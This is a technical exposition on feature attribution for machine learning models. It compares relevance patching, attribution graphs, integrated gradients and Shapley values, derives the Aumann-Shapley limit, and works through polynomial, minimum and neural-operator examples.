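Relevance patching is better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The differences on the residual stream fit Nanda's explanation that attribution patching fails there because the activations are large and layer normalisation makes a linear estimate inaccurate. But the results are weak evidence about large models on varied text. Both methods are at or near their worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, which is still small by current standards, and all the prompts come from a few sentence templates.

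Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compare relevance patching with the integrated gradients variant only through the circuits each method selects. On a task where Pythia-70M had to match a verb to its subject, they replaced all activations outside the selected circuit with average activations and measured how much of the model's performance remained. The two methods did about equally well, although integrated gradients needed ten steps.

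Relevance patching still makes errors that DeepLIFT would avoid. Suppose patching lowers a ReLU's weighted sum from 1 to $-3$, so its output falls by 1. The slope and the LRP factor are both 1 in the original run, so attribution patching and relevance patching both predict a fall of 4. DeepLIFT with the patch run as its baseline would use the ratio $\tfrac14$ and predict a fall of 1. It would need only two forward passes and one backward pass, plus a rule for products, such as the Shapley rule.

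### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, hold more of the model constant. They replace the MLP layers with more interpretable features, then fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for one prompt. The input to each feature is then a linear function of the earlier features' activations. The weight of each edge in the graph is the earlier feature's activation times the derivative of the later feature's input with respect to that activation, which is gradient times input.

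Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley value with a zero baseline would all give the same edges, but only because the model being explained has changed to one in which each step is linear. This linear version matches the substitute model on that one prompt, but it can be inaccurate once an intervention changes where a head attends. For the gated signal, the corresponding graph would have no edge from $x_1$, even though switching $x_1$ off removes 0.381 of the output.

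## From the Shapley value to integrated gradients by smaller steps

If we split each feature's change into smaller and smaller steps and treat each step as a player, the Shapley value of a smooth model approaches integrated gradients. This limit is called the Aumann-Shapley value, and it comes from the theory of games with so many players that no single player matters.

### Games with a continuum of players

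A small shareholder has almost no influence on a company vote, but thousands of small shareholders together can decide it. Game theorists model such situations as non-atomic games, in which the players form a continuum, such as the points between 0 and 1. In *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, Aumann and Shapley (1968) describe these as games in which no individual player has any special significance. They developed the theory at length in their 1974 book.

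In such a game we can't list all the orders of the players and average over them, and a single player adds nothing anyway. We can still ask what a whole group of players should receive. Suppose a coalition $S$ holds a fraction $\mu_i(S)$ of each of $n$ resources, and its worth is

$$v(S) = f\big(\mu_1(S), \dots, \mu_n(S)\big), \qquad f(0, \dots, 0) = 0$$

If $f$ has continuous partial derivatives, the value of the group $S$ is

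$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mu_i(S) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(t, \dots, t)\, dt$$

This is the diagonal formula. It uses derivatives only at points where all $n$ fractions are equal.

We can see why by imagining that the players arrive in random order. When a fraction $t$ of them has arrived, those present are a random sample of the population. Because the players are so small and numerous, this sample holds almost exactly a fraction $t$ of every resource. The next player to arrive therefore joins a coalition at the point $(t, \dots, t)$ and contributes an amount determined by the derivatives there. The integral averages this contribution over arrival times. Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, describes this as a player's expected marginal contribution to a perfect sample of the population, where every sample size is equally likely.

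For a model, let each feature be a group of tiny players, each responsible for a tiny part of that feature's change. If a fraction $a_i$ of feature $i$'s players has joined, the feature has the value $x'_i + a_i(x_i - x'_i)$. The players of feature $i$ hold all of resource $i$ and none of the others. By the diagonal formula and the chain rule, together they receive

$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\, dt$$

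which is integrated gradients. The attribution to a feature is thus the combined Aumann-Shapley value of all the tiny players that make up the feature.

This value is the same for any two games that agree on all coalitions close to a perfect sample, a property Neyman calls striking. The property is the general reason why integrated gradients does not depend on a model's outputs at mixed inputs, where some features are at the baseline and the others are unchanged. This is useful when mixed inputs are unrealistic. Sundararajan and Najmi note that, with a black baseline, integrated gradients uses darker versions of the original picture, while the discrete Shapley value uses pictures in which some pixels are black and the others unchanged.

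### Sharing a joint cost

Economists use the same formula to divide a joint cost. If $n$ users demand the quantities $q_1, \dots, q_n$ and serving them all costs $C(q)$, the Aumann-Shapley method charges user $i$

$$q_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial q_i}(tq)\, dt$$

The integral is a price per unit, equal to the average marginal cost as all the demands grow together from zero, each in proportion to its final size. If $C$ is the model and $q$ is the input, this is integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

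For example, suppose two towns need 9 and 16 units of water, and a joint supply of $Q$ units costs $\sqrt{Q}$. The total cost is $\sqrt{25} = 5$. When both demands have reached a fraction $t$ of their final size, one more unit costs $1/(10\sqrt{t})$, whichever town it goes to. This averages 0.2 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, so the towns pay $9 \times 0.2 = 1.8$ and $16 \times 0.2 = 3.2$.

The discrete Shapley value, which the cost-sharing literature calls the Shapley-Shubik method, adds each town's whole demand in one step. The smaller town adds 3 to the cost if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, and the larger town adds 4 or 2. Each town pays the average over the two orders, which is 2 for the smaller town and 3 for the larger. The smaller town now pays more per unit than the larger one for the same water.

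In cost sharing, demands start from zero and are never negative, and the cost never falls when demand rises. A model and its baseline need not meet these conditions, but Sundararajan and Najmi show how to convert the problem into one that does, if the model's derivatives are bounded. They measure each feature as a change from the baseline and reverse the sign of any feature that decreases. They then add a linear function steep enough to make the sum increasing. Subtracting the linear function's cost shares from those of the sum gives integrated gradients for the original model.

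A simpler conversion would compute cost shares at the input and at the baseline, both starting from zero, and subtract the baseline shares from the input shares. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, warn against this because the result describes a change from the baseline to zero and then to the input. For $f = x_1 x_2$ with baseline $(1, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$, the cost shares are $(0, 0)$ at the baseline and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ at the input. Subtracting them gives half the credit to $x_1$, which hasn't changed. Integrated gradients with the actual baseline gives $(0, 1)$.

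### From one jump to many small steps

We can also derive the Aumann-Shapley value from the ordinary Shapley value using only finite games. If we divide each feature's change into $m$ equal steps and treat every step as a player, $n$ features give $nm$ players. The steps of one feature are interchangeable, so the model's input depends only on how many steps each feature has completed. After $k_i$ steps, feature $i$ has the value $x'_i + \tfrac{k_i}{m}(x_i - x'_i)$.

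A random order of the steps is now a random staircase across a grid from the baseline to the input. The attribution to feature $i$ is the total change in output during that feature's own steps, averaged over all orders. With two features, there are only two staircases for $m = 1$, which run along the edges of a rectangle, but six for $m = 2$ and 184,756 for $m = 10$.

When $m$ is large, almost all the staircases stay close to the diagonal. To show this, give every step an independent random arrival time between 0 and 1, which makes all orders equally likely. At time $t$, each of feature $i$'s steps has arrived with probability $t$. The fraction of the feature's change completed by then has mean $t$ and variance

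$$\frac{t(1 - t)}{m}$$

Its standard deviation is therefore at most $1/(2\sqrt{m})$, which is 0.16 for $m = 10$, 0.05 for $m = 100$ and 0.005 for $m = 10{,}000$.

A step of feature $i$ that arrives at time $t$ changes the feature by $(x_i - x'_i)/m$. The output changes by about this amount times the partial derivative at the current point, which lies close to $x' + t(x - x')$. The feature has $m$ such steps, with arrival times spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its attribution is approximately

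$$m \int_0^1 \frac{x_i - x'_i}{m}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\, dt$$

The two factors of $m$ cancel and leave integrated gradients.

The approximation replaces a derivative near the diagonal with the derivative on the diagonal. This works if the partial derivatives are continuous on the whole box between $x'$ and $x$. Neyman's survey states the result under this condition and allows steps of unequal size, as long as the largest step shrinks to zero.

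ReLU networks do not meet the condition, because their slopes jump at kinks. But the limit is still integrated gradients if the straight line crosses kinks only at isolated points. The gradient is constant near every other point on the line, and the slopes are bounded, so the isolated points do not affect the integral. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at $(2, 1)$, the attribution to $x_2$ is 0.5 for $m = 1$, 0.667 for $m = 2$ and 0.65 for $m = 3$. It converges to the integrated gradients value of $\tfrac23$, though not steadily.

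The idea of a limit of finite games is older than the 1974 book. Kannai (1966), in *Values of games with a continuum of players*, defined the value of certain continuum games as such a limit. Sun and Sundararajan applied the idea to attribution in 2011. They defined the Aumann-Shapley method for any starting point and end point, using the formula that was named integrated gradients six years later. They also remarked that random walks on finer and finer grids lead from the Shapley-Shubik method to this formula, under "some basic regularity conditions".

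In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues applied the formula to deep networks and noted that it corresponds to Aumann-Shapley cost sharing, but they did not repeat the grid argument. Sundararajan and Najmi restated that argument in 2020. Both versions are informal. The proof by arrival times, with its precise condition on the derivatives, comes from the game theory literature that Neyman surveys.

### A worked example

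For example, the attributions for $f = x_1^2 x_2$ change with $m$. The output rises from 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$ to 1 at the input $(1, 1)$. For $m = 1$, changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so each gets $\tfrac12$.

For $m = 2$, each feature moves from 0 to $\tfrac12$ and then to 1. The six possible orders divide the output as follows, where "1" stands for a step of $x_1$ and "2" for a step of $x_2$:

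| Order of the steps | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| 1, 2, 2, 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 2, 1, 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2, 1, 2, 1 | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The averages are $\tfrac{7}{12}$ for $x_1$ and $\tfrac{5}{12}$ for $x_2$.

For general $m$, consider the $j$-th step of $x_1$, which takes it from $(j-1)/m$ to $j/m$. This raises $x_1^2$ by

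$$\frac{j^2 - (j-1)^2}{m^2} = \frac{2j - 1}{m^2}$$

and raises the output by this amount times the current value of $x_2$. The $m$ steps of $x_1$ leave $m + 1$ gaps in the order, counting the ends, and each step of $x_2$ is equally likely to fall into any of them. Exactly $j$ of the gaps come before the $j$-th step of $x_1$. On average, $x_2$ has therefore completed a fraction $j/(m+1)$ of its change by then, and the attribution to $x_1$ is

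$$\sum_{j=1}^m \frac{2j-1}{m^2} \cdot \frac{j}{m+1} = \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)} \left( \frac{m(m+1)(2m+1)}{3} - \frac{m(m+1)}{2} \right) = \frac{4m - 1}{6m}$$

| Steps per feature, $m$ | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| 10 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| 100 | 0.665 | 0.335 |
| Limit | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Integrated gradients follows the straight line on which both features equal $t$, so the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $2x_1x_2 = 2t^2$. Its average over the line is $\tfrac23$, which matches the limit. The gap between the $m$-step value and this limit is exactly $1/(6m)$, so doubling the number of steps halves it.

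Only the steps of $x_1$ matter here, because the output is linear in $x_2$ and the average position of $x_2$ at the $j$-th step of $x_1$ is $j/(m+1)$ however finely we cut $x_2$. If we left $x_1$ whole and cut only $x_2$, the attribution to $x_1$ would stay at $\tfrac12$. This is why the theorem requires every step to become small. It also suggests why integrated gradients equals the discrete Shapley value on functions that are linear in each feature separately.

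### When the path runs along a kink

For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, the straight line from the baseline to the input lies entirely on the kink, where $x_1 = x_2$. The gradient is $(1, 0)$ where $x_1 < x_2$ and $(0, 1)$ where $x_1 > x_2$, but it does not exist on the line itself. The formula for integrated gradients is therefore undefined.

Software will return an answer anyway, but the answer depends on how one writes the function. One can write the minimum as

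$$x_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) \quad \text{or} \quad x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

If the software assigns the ReLU a slope of zero at zero, the computed attributions are $(0, 1)$ for the expression on the left and $(1, 0)$ for the one on the right. Implementation invariance fails here because the computation uses a gradient where the function has none.

The step-by-step Shapley value does not have this problem. The two features play identical roles, so each gets $\tfrac12$ for every $m$ and in the limit.

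Moving the input slightly off the diagonal makes integrated gradients well defined but unstable. At $(1, 1.001)$ it attributes the whole output to $x_1$, and at $(1.001, 1)$ to $x_2$. The step-by-step value has the same limits but approaches them slowly, because the staircases need millions of steps per feature before they reliably stay on one side of a kink this close.

With three features, even the limit can depend on how we cut them into steps. Neyman reports that Aumann and Shapley showed that the minimum of three independent measures has no single limiting value. An example is $\min(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ at $(1, 1, 1)$. If every feature has $m$ steps, each gets $\tfrac13$ by symmetry. If we instead cut $x_1$ into $m^2$ steps, then at time $t$, $x_1$ is almost exactly $t$, while $x_2$ and $x_3$ fluctuate around $t$ much more widely. So $x_1$ is the smallest only when both of the others are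 above $t$, which has probability about $\tfrac14$. The attributions tend to $(\tfrac14, \tfrac38, \tfrac38)$, although the function is symmetric.

Jean-François Mertens's *The Shapley value in the non differentiable case* (1988) avoids this dependence by taking the derivatives at points slightly off the diagonal and averaging them over random displacements. For separate features, the displacements are independent draws from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. When we add independent Cauchy variables, their widths add up, so a feature's total displacement has the same width however we divide its players. The method gives $\tfrac12$ each for two features and $\tfrac13$ each for three. It also applies to glove markets, in which some traders own left gloves and others own right gloves. Only pairs have worth, so a coalition's worth is the minimum of its two stocks.

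Jumps in the output cause a different problem. Let $f$ be 1 if $2x_1 + x_2 \geq 1.5$ and 0 otherwise. At $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives $(0, 0)$, as it does for any step function. The discrete Shapley value is $(1, 0)$, because raising $x_1$ alone crosses the threshold, while raising $x_2$ alone does not.

With many small steps, the attributions tend to $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$, in proportion to the weights. This follows from a theorem, given in Neyman's survey, on votes in which each player has a small weight. DeepLIFT also gives $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$ if a single unit with this threshold computes the function.

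### When the input is a function

For most models, cutting features into steps only serves to connect two formulas. The number of players matters in practice when the input is a function, such as the temperature along a metal rod. A neural operator is a network that learns to map such a function to another, for example the temperature a minute later. The same trained network accepts the input on a coarse or a fine grid.

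Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) point out in *OperatorSHAP* that Shapley values do not carry over between grids in this way. Each grid point is a player, so halving the spacing along the rod doubles the number of players and changes every attribution. *OperatorSHAP* therefore treats the attribution as a density, like population density. Integrating it over a region gives that region's contribution to the prediction at a chosen point.

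To connect this density with the Aumann-Shapley value, they divide the domain among a fixed number of smooth, overlapping bumps. A coalition is a region, and it scales each bump of the input by the share of that bump it covers. The network's output is then a function of finitely many measures, so the diagonal formula applies if the network is smooth. They prove that a standard type of neural operator is smooth enough if its activation functions are. In this setting, the diagonal formula is integrated gradients, except that changes in bumps of the input function replace changes in single features. *Vector Measure Games Based on Measures with Values in an Infinite Dimensional Vector Space* (Milchtaich, 1998) had already extended the diagonal formula to measures with values in infinite-dimensional spaces.

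The theorem does not quite cover the method as used in practice. Stiller and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns one fixed set of bumps, while their training uses a new set for every grid, in effect switching single grid points on and off.

As the grid is refined, the Shapley value, which switches points on one at a time, and integrated gradients, which raises all points together gradually, can approach different limits. Suppose a model multiplies the average of $u$ by the average of $u^2$, where $u$ is 1 on the left half of the domain and 2 on the right half. With a zero baseline, the output is $1.5 \times 2.5 = 3.75$. The Shapley value of the right half, summed over its grid points, is 2.75 on every grid that separates the halves, however fine. Integrated gradients gives the right half 2.83. The results differ because switching on a random half of the points reduces the average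 of $u^2$ to about half its full value, while halving $u$ everywhere reduces it to a quarter.

How much this matters for trained networks has to be measured. OperatorSHAP trains a second neural operator to predict the attribution density. During training, the density's integral over random sets of grid points has to match the change in output when only those points are switched on. Stiller and colleagues compared the resulting attributions with Shapley values they estimated from 300,000 model runs. The table shows the median correlations for two models of fluid flow. The Shapley estimator KernelSHAP was limited to 1,024 to 2,048 runs.

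| Model | Grid points | Integrated gradients | OperatorSHAP | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers' equation | 64 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Burgers' equation | 256 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.946 |
| Burgers' equation | 1,024 | 0.958 | 0.900 | 0.050 |
| Shallow water | 64 | 0.729 | 0.996 | 0.970 |
| Shallow water | 256 | 0.915 | 0.964 | 0.927 |
| Shallow water | 1,024 | 0.898 | 0.923 | 0.136 |

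Integrated gradients comes close to the Shapley values on Burgers' equation, but this is weak evidence that a finer grid makes the two methods agree more closely. Stiller and colleagues explain that most of their models are nearly additive, and on an additive model the two methods agree on any grid. The shallow water results are more informative because the methods clearly differ on the coarse grid. The correlation rises as the grid becomes finer, then falls slightly. The fall is hard to interpret because the reference values for 1,024 players are estimates and may be noisy.

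They also explained a yes-or-no output, which is 1 if the model's prediction is closer to the prediction for the real input than to the one for the baseline. Integrated gradients again returned zero everywhere. On the same two models, OperatorSHAP's correlations with the estimated Shapley values were between 0.83 and 0.99.

OperatorSHAP needs only one pass through the second network and two through the model for each explanation, but training takes a lot of computation. With training included, it takes less computation than the standard Shapley estimators only after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the model and the estimator. Where integrated gradients was equally accurate at predicting the effect of switching on random sets of points, it took only 1.5 to 1.9 times as long per explanation as OperatorSHAP and required no training. Integrated gradients is therefore more practical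 for a smooth model with accessible gradients, unless one needs a very large number of explanations.

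## Polynomials and the minimum, where integrated gradients meets or misses the Shapley value

For $x_1^2 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, the discrete Shapley value is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and integrated gradients gives $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$. In general, with a zero baseline, integrated gradients divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally among the variables that appear in it. Every polynomial is a sum of such products, so this rule lets us compare the two methods on any polynomial.

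### The exponent rule

Take a single term

$$f(x) = c\, x_1^{k_1} x_2^{k_2} \cdots x_m^{k_m}$$

in which every exponent is at least 1, and let $K = k_1 + \dots + k_m$. On the straight line from zero to $x$, each feature equals $\alpha$ times its final value. Differentiating lowers the exponent of $x_i$ by one and brings down a factor of $k_i$, so

$$x_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) = k_i\, \alpha^{K-1} f(x)$$

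The integral of $\alpha^{K-1}$ from 0 to 1 is $1/K$. Integrated gradients therefore gives feature $i$ the amount

$$\frac{k_i}{K}\, f(x)$$

In the Shapley calculation, the term stays at zero until all $m$ features have switched to their input values. In any order, the last of them to switch gets all of $f(x)$. Each feature is last in $1/m$ of the orders, so each gets $f(x)/m$, whatever its exponent.

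With both methods, the attributions for a sum of functions are the sums of the attributions for its terms, so we can expand any polynomial and compute the attributions for each term separately.

For a baseline other than zero, we first write each feature as $x_i = x'_i + u_i$ and expand in the changes $u_i$, which do start from zero. For example, $x_1 x_2^2$ becomes

$$x'_1 x_2'^2 + x_2'^2 u_1 + 2x'_1 x'_2 u_2 + x'_1 u_2^2 + 2x'_2 u_1 u_2 + u_1 u_2^2$$

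The methods differ only in how they divide the last term. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a third of it and the Shapley value gives $x_1$ half, so their attributions to $x_1$ differ by $u_1 u_2^2 / 6$ for every baseline. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) derives both attributions for this function without expanding it, and its formulas differ by the same amount.

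### Multilinear functions

In a multilinear function, where no variable has an exponent above 1, integrated gradients gives each of the $m$ variables in a term the share $1/m$, as the Shapley value does. The function stays multilinear when the baseline moves, so the two methods agree for every input and every baseline. They still agree if we add smooth functions of single features, because they agree on additive models.

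Sun and Sundararajan give a business example. A firm's spending on an imported good is the amount it buys times the price in the foreign currency times the exchange rate. Suppose the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. Spending then rises from 4 to 90, an increase of 86.

| Method | Amount | Price | Exchange rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times difference | 18 | 82.5 | 30 | 130.5 |
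| Integrated gradients and Shapley value | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 | 86 |

Gradient times difference overshoots because it multiplies each factor's change by the final values of the other two. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give the same answer, even though integrated gradients raises all three factors together and the Shapley value switches them one at a time.

### Owen's formula

The Shapley value uses only the model's outputs at the baseline, the input and the mixed inputs, which we can picture as the corners of a cube. In 1972, the game theorist Guillermo Owen found a way to assign values to the rest of the cube so that the Shapley value becomes an integral along its diagonal.

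Let each feature $j$ be present with probability $p_j$, independently of the others. The expected worth of the resulting set of features is

$$F(p) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} v(S) \prod_{j \in S} p_j \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - p_j)$$

This function is the multilinear extension of $v$. It is linear in each $p_j$, and at a corner, where every probability is 0 or 1, it equals $v$. Owen's theorem, which Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use to estimate Shapley values, is

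$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i}(t, \dots, t)\, dt$$

To prove it, note that $F$ is linear in $p_i$, so its derivative is the expected worth with $i$ present minus the expected worth with $i$ absent. On the diagonal, every other feature is present with probability $t$, which gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i}(t, \dots, t) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]\, t^s (1-t)^{n-1-s}$$

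where $s$ is the number of features in $S$. It remains to integrate the powers of $t$. As Wei and Wei (2025), in *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors*, point out, the proof rests on the Beta integral

$$\int_0^1 t^s (1-t)^{n-1-s}\, dt = \frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!}$$

The right-hand side is exactly the weight of a set of size $s$ in Shapley's formula, so this completes the proof.

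The Beta integral follows from random arrival times. Suppose the $n$ features arrive at independent, uniformly random times between 0 and 1. If feature $i$ arrives at time $t$, the probability that exactly the $s$ features in $S$ have arrived before it is $t^s (1-t)^{n-1-s}$. The integral averages this over $t$, which gives the overall probability that exactly the features in $S$ arrive before $i$. The right-hand side is the same probability, found by counting orders.

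### Two ways to read the formula

Owen's integral is integrated gradients applied to the multilinear extension $F$, with the all-absent corner as the baseline and the all-present corner as the input. Integrated gradients on $F$ therefore always returns the Shapley value, even if the model itself is a step function with no useful gradient.

The two methods thus differ only in the function they use inside the cube. For $x_1^2 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, the model is $p_1^2 p_2$ there, while its extension is $p_1 p_2$, because only the corner with both features present has a nonzero output. At the centre of the cube, the extension equals the model's average output over all the corners, while the model gives its output at the point halfway along the line. A multilinear model equals its extension when we measure each feature as a fraction of its change, which again proves that the methods agree on such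 models.

This also makes exact Shapley values quick to compute for multilinear models. Along the straight line, the gradient is a polynomial in $\alpha$ of degree at most $n - 1$. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard rule for choosing points and weights, integrates such a polynomial exactly with about $n/2$ points. For 100 features, 50 gradient evaluations replace $2^{100}$ model runs. Wei and Wei discuss this for games in which the worth of a group is a product of one number per player.

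For other models, the extension's gradient still requires a sum over $2^{n-1}$ sets. Liu and colleagues estimate it by sampling sets of features at 11 or 21 values of $t$. The two ends of the diagonal need no sampling because the sum has only one nonzero term there.

At the all-present corner, that term is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i}(1, \dots, 1) = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

which is the leave-one-out effect, the drop in output when one removes feature $i$ alone. Occlusion is therefore gradient times input on the extension, since every $p_i$ is 1 there. It has the same relation to the Shapley value as gradient times input has to integrated gradients, and the same weakness. This is why occlusion failed on $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$. The extension is $p_1 + p_2 - p_1 p_2$, whose gradient is zero at the all-present corner. On the diagonal each slope is $1 - t$,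 which averages to the Shapley value of $\tfrac12$.

### Conditions for equality

Ward and colleagues prove that integrated gradients equals the Shapley value for any sum of single-feature functions and two-feature products, such as $g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + 3x_1x_2$. With two features, integrated gradients uses the diagonal of a rectangle, while the Shapley value averages two paths along its edges, one on each side of the diagonal. By Stokes' theorem, the attribution along each edge path differs from that along the diagonal by the integral of the mixed derivative over the area between them. For a two-feature product, the mixed derivative is constant and the two areas are equal, so the differences have the same size and opposite signs, and they cancel in the average. With more features, the proof pairs each order of the features with its reverse.

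This condition agrees with the exponent rule but is narrower than necessary. Ward and colleagues describe the extension beyond additive functions as limited to two-feature products, but the methods also agree on $x_1 x_2 x_3$. The pairing argument does not cover this case, because at $(1, 1, 1)$ the order 1, 2, 3 and its reverse average to $(\tfrac12, 0, \tfrac12)$, while all six orders average to $\tfrac13$ for each feature.

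A different condition comes from Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*. (This Owen is the statistician Art Owen.) They rescale the features so that each one, now called $z_j$, goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. They then prove equality for products of the form

$$f(z) = h(z_1)\, h(z_2) \cdots h(z_m)$$

with the same differentiable function $h$ for every feature, and for sums of such products. The Shapley values are equal by symmetry, and integrated gradients gives each feature

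$$\int_0^1 h'(t)\, h(t)^{m-1}\, dt = \frac{h(1)^m - h(0)^m}{m}$$

which is the same equal share.

If $h(z) = z^2$, the exponents are equal and the rule gives the same result. If $h(z) = e^z$, the expansion of $e^{z_1 + z_2}$ contains $\tfrac12 z_1^2 z_2$ and $\tfrac12 z_1 z_2^2$. The methods divide each term differently, but the differences cancel when both variables go from 0 to 1. More generally, if a smooth function of the rescaled features does not change when we swap any two of them, both methods divide the change in output equally, whether or not the function is a product.

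The rescaling limits this result to particular inputs. For $e^{x_1 + x_2}$ with a zero baseline, both methods give 3.19 to each feature at $(1, 1)$. At $(5, 1)$ the rescaled function is $e^{5z_1 + z_2}$, which is not symmetric. Integrated gradients then gives the two features about 335 and 67, while the Shapley value gives them about 274 and 128.

Sun and Sundararajan state that integrated gradients and the Shapley value coincide if and only if the function is the sum of a multilinear and an additive function. This must mean that they agree for every baseline and input, because $x_1^2 x_2^2$ is not of this form and the methods agree on it whenever the baseline is zero. They differ when the baseline is $(1, 0)$ and the input is $(2, 1)$, where integrated gradients gives $(\tfrac76, \tfrac{17}{6})$ and the Shapley value is $(\tfrac32, \tfrac52)$.

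For smooth functions, the exponent rule shows why the condition is necessary. When the input is near the baseline, the lowest-order terms on which the methods differ are those in $u_i u_j^2$, whose coefficients are half the third derivatives $\partial^3 f / \partial x_i \partial x_j^2$. If the methods agree for every baseline and every input near it, these derivatives must be zero everywhere, so the curvature of $f$ in $x_j$ depends only on $x_j$. Subtracting a suitable function of each feature from $f$ then leaves a remainder with no curvature in any single feature, so the remainder is multilinear.

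### The cube of a sum

Sundararajan and Najmi compare the methods on $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$ with a zero baseline. The output is 216, and the exponent rule divides it as follows:

| Term | Value | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1^3$ | 125 | $(125, 0)$ | $(125, 0)$ |
| $3x_1^2 x_2$ | 75 | $(50, 25)$ | $(37.5, 37.5)$ |
| $3x_1 x_2^2$ | 15 | $(5, 10)$ | $(7.5, 7.5)$ |
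| $x_2^3$ | 1 | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| Total | 216 | $(180, 36)$ | $(170, 46)$ |

Integrated gradients must divide the output in the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs, because the function is a single unit with cubing as its nonlinearity. Sundararajan and Najmi call this requirement proportionality, meaning that attributions must be proportional to the features if the model depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. They find the integrated gradients result "a bit more principled" here. That judgement is reasonable if the features are amounts of the same thing, such as two towns' demand for water. If they are separate causes that someone can only switch on or off, there is no particular reason to prefer a 5 to 1 ratio.

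### The minimum of two features

Their other example is $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(5, 1)$, again with a zero baseline. Along the straight line from the baseline, the features are $5\alpha$ and $\alpha$, so $x_2$ is always the smaller. The gradient is $(0, 1)$ along the whole line, and integrated gradients gives $(0, 1)$.

The February 2020 preprint lists Shapley values of 2.5 and $-1.5$, but its own definition gives $\tfrac12$ for each feature. The output is $\min(5, 0) = 0$ with only $x_1$ switched on and $\min(0, 1) = 0$ with only $x_2$ switched on. Whichever feature is switched on second therefore raises the output from 0 to $\min(5, 1) = 1$, so each feature averages $\tfrac12$ over the two orders. Neither Shapley value can be negative, because both features rise from the baseline and raising a feature never lowers the minimum.

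The printed numbers probably come from taking the minimum over the present features only. The worth of $x_1$ alone would then be 5, the worth of $x_2$ alone 1, and the worth of both 1, which gives Shapley values of exactly 2.5 for $x_1$ and $-1.5$ for $x_2$. This would also explain the preprint's interpretation that $x_1$ pushes the minimum up and $x_2$ pushes it down.

We can check these results with the maximum. Since $\min(x_1, x_2) + \max(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2$, each method's attributions for the two functions must add up to $(5, 1)$. For the maximum, integrated gradients gives $(5, 0)$ and the Shapley value is $(4.5, 0.5)$, and adding the attributions for the minimum gives $(5, 1)$ in both cases. Feng and colleagues write that integrated gradients gives $x_1$ the whole maximum when $x_1 + x_2 > 0$, but with a zero baseline the condition should be $x_1 > x_2$. At $(1, 2)$, their condition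 would give 1 to the first feature and, by symmetry, 2 to the second, for a total of 3, but the output is 2.

Either answer for the minimum can be useful. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the stocks of two ingredients and the output is the number of cakes a baker can make. Integrated gradients credits the scarce ingredient, which is the one worth buying more of. The Shapley value splits the credit because the baker needs both to make any cakes.

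The example also shows that integrated gradients lacks demand monotonicity, which requires that if the output never falls when a feature rises, the feature's attribution does not fall either. With $x_2 = 1$, raising $x_1$ from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers its integrated gradients attribution from 0.9 to 0, while its Shapley value rises from 0.45 to 0.5. In the cube example, the Shapley value violates proportionality. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that, among methods that satisfy a list of shared axioms and some technical conditions, only the Shapley value has demand monotonicity and only integrated gradients has proportionality.

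### Other methods as ways of sharing Taylor terms

A smooth function behaves like a polynomial with infinitely many terms, its Taylor series around the baseline. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* applies the same idea to this series, describing each method by the share of every term that it gives to each feature. The paper calls a term with one variable an independent effect and a term with several variables an interaction effect.

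The table below gives the shares for a term whose exponents $k_1, \dots, k_m$ add up to $K$. The last column shows them for $x_1^2 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, where the output is 1.

| Method | Share for feature $i$ | Attributions for $x_1^2 x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | $k_i / K$ | $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$ |
| Discrete Shapley value | $1/m$ | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ |
| Occlusion | 1 | $(1, 1)$ |
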